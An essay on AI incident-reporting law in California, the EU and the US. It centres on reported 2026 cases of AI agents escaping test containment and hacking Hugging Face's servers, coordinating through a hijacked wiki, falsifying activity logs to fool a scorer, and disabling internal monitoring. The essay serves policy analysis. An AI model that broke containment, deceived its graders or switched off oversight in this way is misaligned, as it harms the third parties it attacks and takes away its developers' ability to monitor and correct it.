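Hugging Face found the break-in first and had already told law enforcement. The two sides in a later lawsuit give different accounts of what happened next. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own alert came first and that it then contacted Hugging Face, whose evidence confirmed the link.

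The earlier signs matter more for a reporting duty. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, but its on-call staff had identified one on 27 June. If a reporting deadline starts when the company becomes aware, what those staff knew should count as the company's knowledge, just as crash data on Tesla's servers should count as Tesla's knowledge even if nobody there has read it.

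OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitors at the time but did not run them on these tests. The claim is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising bad behaviour in one record afterwards is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions of records. Suppose a company checks 10 million records, of which 1,000 show a serious escape. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 950 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve will be real. This is a serious problem for isolated cases but less serious when 700 agents attack at once, because hundreds of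 alerts from one test are hard to mistake for noise.

Better detection might not have been enough, because staff had evidence of a serious compromise on 5 July and the tests resumed two days later.

### Whether California's law required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. OpenAI has reported no theft of model weights, nobody was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

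The fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to rule out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. However, the agents that discussed tampering with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and a scorer may not count as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

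The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which supports the case for a report. Snow's answer was reasonable on the evidence public at the time, but 16 days later the researchers published their findings on the falsified records, which gave the office good reason to reconsider the question.

A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply, because the agents were at work inside the company. If they had used deception and the risk had increased enough, OpenAI would have had 15 days to file a report. The public cannot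 check whether it filed one, because California keeps these reports confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Whether EU law required a report

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents may not be. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but this does not show that it was required to, because a company that is unsure of its duty has good reason to notify anyway.

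Of the Act's four kinds of harm, the most plausible here is serious harm to property. Hugging Face lost the secrecy of some data but not the data themselves. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems treats damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and copying a file does not meet that test. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive also lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that EU legislators do not normally treat data as property. The best argument for harm to property is that Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised machines, but rebuilding software on undamaged computers is probably not serious enough.

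If the stolen data had included personal information, the break-in might also have led to a breach of fundamental rights. Hugging Face said in its July notice that it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data.

A serious "cybersecurity breach", which must be reported within five days, is a more promising basis for a duty to report. The breach must be related to the model, and act legal notes that cyberattacks count. The Commission was probably thinking of attacks on a model, because it justifies the rule by the provider's duty to protect the model, whereas at Hugging Face the model carried out the attack.

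Even so, a break-in that a model carries out is related to that model in the ordinary sense of "related". The Code of Practice also bases its deadlines on what a model's involvement led to, and does not limit them to attacks on the provider. A regulator that rejected this argument could still point to OpenAI's compromised cluster, if the cluster counted as part of the model's infrastructure.

That second argument would also make the deadline earlier. If OpenAI's duty began when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a report was due by 25 July. If the compromise of an internal server, which staff found on 5 July, was a serious breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. An official who read it then could at least have asked why the tests had resumed.

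The hardest question is whether the reporting duties cover an unreleased model. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. Küsters relies on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. He adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of marketed models. The Commission's guidelines cover incidents in testing only if the provider later releases the model.

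Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in "real world conditions" from the Act, which defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI meant to keep them inside the laboratory, so their escape does not fit the definition.

The case for the exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which appears to have been on the market already. Its agents used the message board, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was offering the model in the EU by then, Küsters' argument does not cover it, because the model was no longer being tested before release.

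OpenAI therefore probably had to report what GPT-5.6 Sol did, if that was a serious breach by itself, but may have had no duty to report the internal model's much larger part. This is bad for safety because, as Küsters observes, companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption applies when a dangerous ability is most likely to first appear. He compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones.

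### The German wiki and other incidents

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, discovered this. Reuters linked the agents to OpenAI in early September, and the company, whose leadership had known for weeks, confirmed the link on 5 September.

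The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so its deadline would be 5 or 15 days, depending on how the incident is classified. If OpenAI filed only after publicly confirming the incident, it almost certainly missed the shorter deadline and may have missed the longer one.

It is unclear whether either deadline applied. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Wikis normally let visitors edit them, so the agents may not have broken into this one, and its owner was not using it. The case for compulsory reporting is therefore weaker for the wiki than for Hugging Face, even before considering whether the agents ran on a released model.

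The table compares these two cases with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police:

| Incident | Who found it first | Which authority the company told | Time before the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | AI Office | 8 days after the break-in ended, to the public |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | About 4 months after the takeover, to the public |
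| False police tip | Anthropic, in late September | Philadelphia police | More than 2 months after the tip, to the police |

The police tip might have led to a wrongful arrest, but without such an arrest it is hard to fit into any category in the EU's or California's rules. Anthropic also took far longer to discover the tip than to report it, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference.

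Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real.

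A human mistake had given these models internet access, so they did not have to escape. That difference matters for preventing a repeat but matters little for reporting, because the companies whose systems the models entered suffered a break-in either way. Anthropic disclosed its incidents publicly after OpenAI did, so the attention given to Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Meta has disclosed an incident of the same kind. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents or the German wiki.

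Some incidents may fall under other laws, whether or not the AI Act applies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* links to a separate entry on OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. If the images showed identifiable people in the EU, data protection law could have required OpenAI to notify a privacy regulator within 72 hours.

### What outside investigators could establish

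OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work at its offices for a total of six days. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them and did not pay them. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The researchers could establish what the agents did, and could establish why from the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents already had the answers and had gone to Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. This corrected the simple explanation that they had gone there to steal the answers.

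The researchers could not establish what OpenAI knew or when. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week, so it left out the signs in May and the compromise of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

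The researchers' findings are therefore strong evidence about the models but very weak evidence about OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their work but said it hardly dealt with the company's organisational failures.

Another group, researchers at the start-up Parse, worked from traces the agents had left elsewhere and published a reconstruction on 25 September. They found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links during the attack and had tried to reach Hugging Face's private staff messages, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. Parse's work shows that outsiders can learn a lot without a company's permission when agents leave public traces, but the traces could not show what managers had discussed.

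The database lists a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives about security months before the incident and been ignored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, such as going against what users wanted, escaping from tests and fabricating results. This is a minimum, because METR can count only the incidents it learns about.

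### What regulators did next

The Commission has responded cautiously. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take. He added that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. When TNW reported on the matter in September, the Commission had not announced any enforcement step. Its power to fine OpenAI began after the Hugging Face break-in but before the company confirmed the takeover of the wiki.

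California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state did not have to wait for an incident that met SB 53's threshold. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The agents allegedly escaped containment more than 80 times, according to Katz (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

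*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Other companies' disclosures support the last point, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI missed its own warning signs. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal messages from May and June, which the outside researchers did not examine.

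Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success by early September, according to Mission Local. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was reportedly stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers at the end of September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Neither Congress nor the commission could rely on a federal duty to report AI incidents, because the United States has no comprehensive AI law.

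## Proposals to repair incident reporting after 2026

California officials said their law did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, and it is uncertain whether EU law did. Two think tanks have since published detailed plans for closing such gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for the EU and the American states. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) proposes seven changes to SB 53. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has asked for narrower changes to it. Britain has no such law, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in UK rules.

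### California's order and its results so far

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on four ideas: placing independent auditors inside the largest developers' labs, having auditors verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kind of loss of control that companies had recently disclosed. The order also requires the state to publish, by 1 May 2027, its criteria for certifying such auditors. It did not change what companies must report, because only the legislature can amend SB 53.

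The agency's report came out on 18 November. It recommends reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown. The shorter deadline alone would not have changed the Hugging Face case, because that event did not count as an incident and so had no reporting deadline.

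Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order to prepare state agencies for bills based on the report (Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents (Lost Coast Outpost (2026), in *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*). The disclosure requirement matters more for cases like the Hugging Face one, where nobody was hurt.

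### Near misses or only actual harm

GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI would both make companies report near misses, because harm is rare and a regulator that hears only about harm learns slowly. Suppose agents cause two serious break-ins a year and get past one safeguard in another 200 cases before a second stops them. Two break-ins are too few to show which safeguard fails most often, but if 120 of the 200 near misses involved the same kind of download server, developers would know what to fix first.

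A near miss can also give warning of a particular accident. OpenAI's staff found agents using a message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Even if that discovery had been reportable, California's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, the day after the attack began. With a 48-hour limit, the report would have been due on 29 June. Requiring a report before the attack would therefore have taken both a duty to report near misses and a shorter deadline.

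Near misses are hard to define narrowly enough. The US federal guidance described below covers events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of an incident. That could include routine behavior in a hacking test, where an agent may try to get past access controls hundreds of times an hour. A better trigger would be an agent getting past at least one barrier that its developer meant to hold. For the EU, Bastians and Herbosch suggest covering only near misses that indicate a material increase in the systemic risk from a model. That would reduce the number of reports, but the company would have to judge the risk.

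### Observable events or the developer's judgement

SB 53 requires a report of a model's deception only if catastrophic risk has materially increased, which the Institute for Law & AI argues no developer can judge with confidence. Its alternative is a list of events that are reportable whether or not they do harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their theft or modification;
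- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or its disruption.

Engineers can usually establish whether a listed event happened without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a list goes out of date, so the institute would let California's Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation. The institute would also require companies to report anything else they consider material to public safety, and to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Colorado's 2024 law had no such detection duty for developers.

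The second item on the list is too broad. A coding assistant that edits a file it was instructed to leave alone has arguably got around a control, and this may happen thousands of times a day. The rule needs a threshold, such as gaining access to a network, account or monitoring system that the developer had put off limits.

The institute would also extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. SB 53 covers only incidents with models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, models trained with less compute will be able to do the same damage.

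### Incidents in training, testing and internal use

OpenAI, GovAI and the institute agree that reporting rules should cover models before release. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

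This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but few other incidents. The table compares five incidents from 2026 against this definition, the institute's list and the federal definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls.

| Incident | OpenAI's request | Institute's list | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
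| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents disable monitoring inside OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents take over a dormant wiki | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Model files visa applications on a live government site | No | Only if the developer considers it material | Probably |
| Model sends police a false tip | No | Only if the developer considers it material | Probably |

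OpenAI's definition leaves out the second case because no other organisation was affected, even though an agent that can switch off its developer's monitoring is a reason for concern about every later test. The federal definition is the best of the three for these cases, but it does not cover an agent that misbehaves mainly because an attacker has planted instructions for it. Cybersecurity rules would have to cover that case.

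One objection is that having to report the results might discourage companies from deliberately provoking bad behaviour in tests, which would be a real loss. SB 53 exempts deception that a test is designed to provoke. The rule could extend this exemption to other provoked behaviour, as long as the effects stay inside the test environment.

### Keeping the evidence

An incident report is of little use if the developer has deleted the records behind it. GovAI wants the law to specify the data that developers must preserve, and the institute would require them to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

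Storing agent transcripts is cheap. A developer that produces 10 million transcripts a day, each of 100 kilobytes, would accumulate one terabyte a day, or about 1,800 terabytes in five years. At an assumed $5 per terabyte a month, keeping all of it would cost about $9,000 a month. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, since transcripts from ordinary use contain customers' documents and conversations, and thieves would value an archive of them.

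The five-year rule also starts too late. It covers evidence of an incident, but a company may not know that it has had one. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false police tip, and outsiders found the wiki messages months after the messages began. Companies should therefore keep all test logs for perhaps a year and move the relevant ones to the five-year archive when they discover an incident.

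GovAI also asks for a more reliable way to find out whose agent did something. Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Agents could carry an identifier that other companies' servers can check, although an escaped agent might remove it. A record of outgoing traffic on the developer's network would be harder for the agent to alter.

### Independent investigation

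The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack worked within limits agreed with OpenAI and could not investigate the company's decisions. GovAI proposes requiring an independent investigation after any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Under its proposal, the Office of Emergency Services could demand records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the developer's systems with outside experts, and publish the findings.

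These powers would have allowed the state to ask why OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding a compromised server. But the same office would receive companies' confidential reports, and a company may write less freely to an office that can later question its staff. American aviation separates these roles by having the FAA regulate airlines and the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents. The board cannot fine anyone, and its conclusions about probable cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. A separate investigation board for AI would cost more than giving new powers to an existing office, but companies would have less reason to fear it.

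Few people can do the auditing, and many of them depend on the companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, Lost Coast Outpost reports. California's November report recommends licensing auditors and suggests that the state might assign them to companies. State assignment is better protection than licensing, because an auditor could then give a bad report without losing its next contract.

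### Risk reports when nothing has happened

The institute would require large frontier developers to report every quarter on each category of catastrophic risk, even without an incident. These reports would replace SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use, and would also cover AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state.

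Regular reports would give officials a baseline for comparing incidents. But they could end up repeating the previous quarter's text, as yearly reviews of medical research sometimes did. Deciding whether a rise in risk is "substantial" also takes as much judgement as the test the institute wants to remove from SB 53. Reporting the same few figures each time would help, such as the share of standard hacking tasks that the newest internal model can complete and the number of times agents got past a control.

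### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

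A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a form describing what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and send back the part of the form with the name on it as a receipt. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymous accounts in a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the same mistake another way, a pilot who filed within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension by showing the receipt, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and cases that show a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone with an FAA violation in the previous five years.

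There is good evidence that protecting people from punishment when they report incidents leads to more reports. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting by law in 2001, and its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The evidence that protection reduces accidents is weaker. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while airlines and regulators were acting on shared safety data. But aircraft also gained better warning systems in those years, and nobody can separate the two effects. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also does not show how often mistakes happen.

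### When a few rival companies hold all the facts

Removing names from incident reports would do little to protect an AI company, because only a handful of companies could have run 1,200 agents in a hacking test. It protects pilots because thousands of others could have made the same mistake.

Aviation and AI also differ in who does the reporting. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, whereas an AI incident report comes from the company after its lawyers have read it, and outsiders seldom have other evidence. A confidential channel would let an engineer who saw an alert report it as a pilot can, and could add facts that the company's report leaves out. California's November report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may have less to lose by speaking.

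For companies, the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme is a closer model than NASA's. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops it immediately and fully fixes the problem to the FAA's satisfaction. GovAI recommends testing such "safe harbor arrangements" for AI. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder version for the EU. The AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring them.

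A safe harbour should not protect a company that knew about a danger and carried on. Under the airline conditions, OpenAI could probably have qualified for protection for the agents it found in June if it had reported them and stopped the tests. It would have lost that protection when it resumed testing in July. The protection should cover only government penalties, so that a company whose servers an agent has damaged can still claim compensation.

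Sharing lessons is harder between rivals, even among airlines, as the TWA crash showed. SB 53 does not allow the state to pass an incident report to other developers. The institute proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness. GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan repairs and having someone check that they carry them out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have belonged to an information-sharing agreement since 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of its use were unclear.

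An alert could leave out names and tell developers to check whether agents in separate tests can write to the same server. This could address a company's fear that an alert will reveal how it trains its models. Several companies had agents enter outside systems in 2026, and they would probably have gained more from such warnings than they would have lost by sharing the information in them.

### The federal route

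The federal government has moved quickly but mostly without binding rules. On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. President Trump also has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that it first acted after a disclosure by Anthropic. Hoefer describes how one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice visa form but filed 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's real website.

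The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In mid-October it adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. Until he does, developers have no agreed list of what to report and no defined point from which "immediately" is measured.

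The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The practices include the definitions of a control incident and a near miss discussed above, and channels for reporting either to the three agencies. They advise companies to keep logs that agents cannot alter, reconstruct what happened, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. If OpenAI had followed the last step in July, it would have kept its tests off until it had dealt with the compromised server.

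The government also has no obviously independent body to examine what companies report. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)).

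The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. That would be a partial safe harbour, but such a federal policy would not by itself stop a state from suing.

### The case against wider duties

Wider duties could produce more reports than officials can read. If 20 developers each had 50 reportable near misses a week, they would send 52,000 reports a year. At two hours each, reading them would take about 60 full-time officials, and an important report could wait for weeks. This is a strong argument against reporting every near miss separately. Companies could instead send monthly totals for minor cases and individual reports when an agent leaves its test environment or interferes with monitoring.

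Reports could also help attackers, because an account of how agents escaped is close to a set of instructions. An office that holds such accounts from every developer is an attractive target. SB 53 already bars the state from publishing anything that would compromise national security or a developer's cybersecurity (text on Counsel Stack), but the reports could still be stolen. The first report could describe the type of weakness, while the developer keeps the technical details on its premises until it has fixed the weakness.

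The risk of being sued is a more serious concern. OpenAI published what its agents had done, and California sued it less than four months later. Other companies may decide to record less. Mandatory reporting partly removes that choice, but Cruise's reports showed that it cannot make a company describe its own mistakes fully. This is the best reason to try a safe harbour with strict conditions.

Large companies can also absorb these costs more easily than smaller ones. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, doubted that smaller companies could adjust as easily. OpenAI may therefore benefit from the rules it requests. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations probably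 costs tens of millions of dollars, so any company that trains at that scale can afford to write a report. Continuous monitoring is the expensive part, and a law could scale that requirement to the number of agents a company runs.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends California's present law, SB 53, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that reports should give legislators the information they need to refine the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before regulating further, but concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, a conclusion the Hugging Face case supports.
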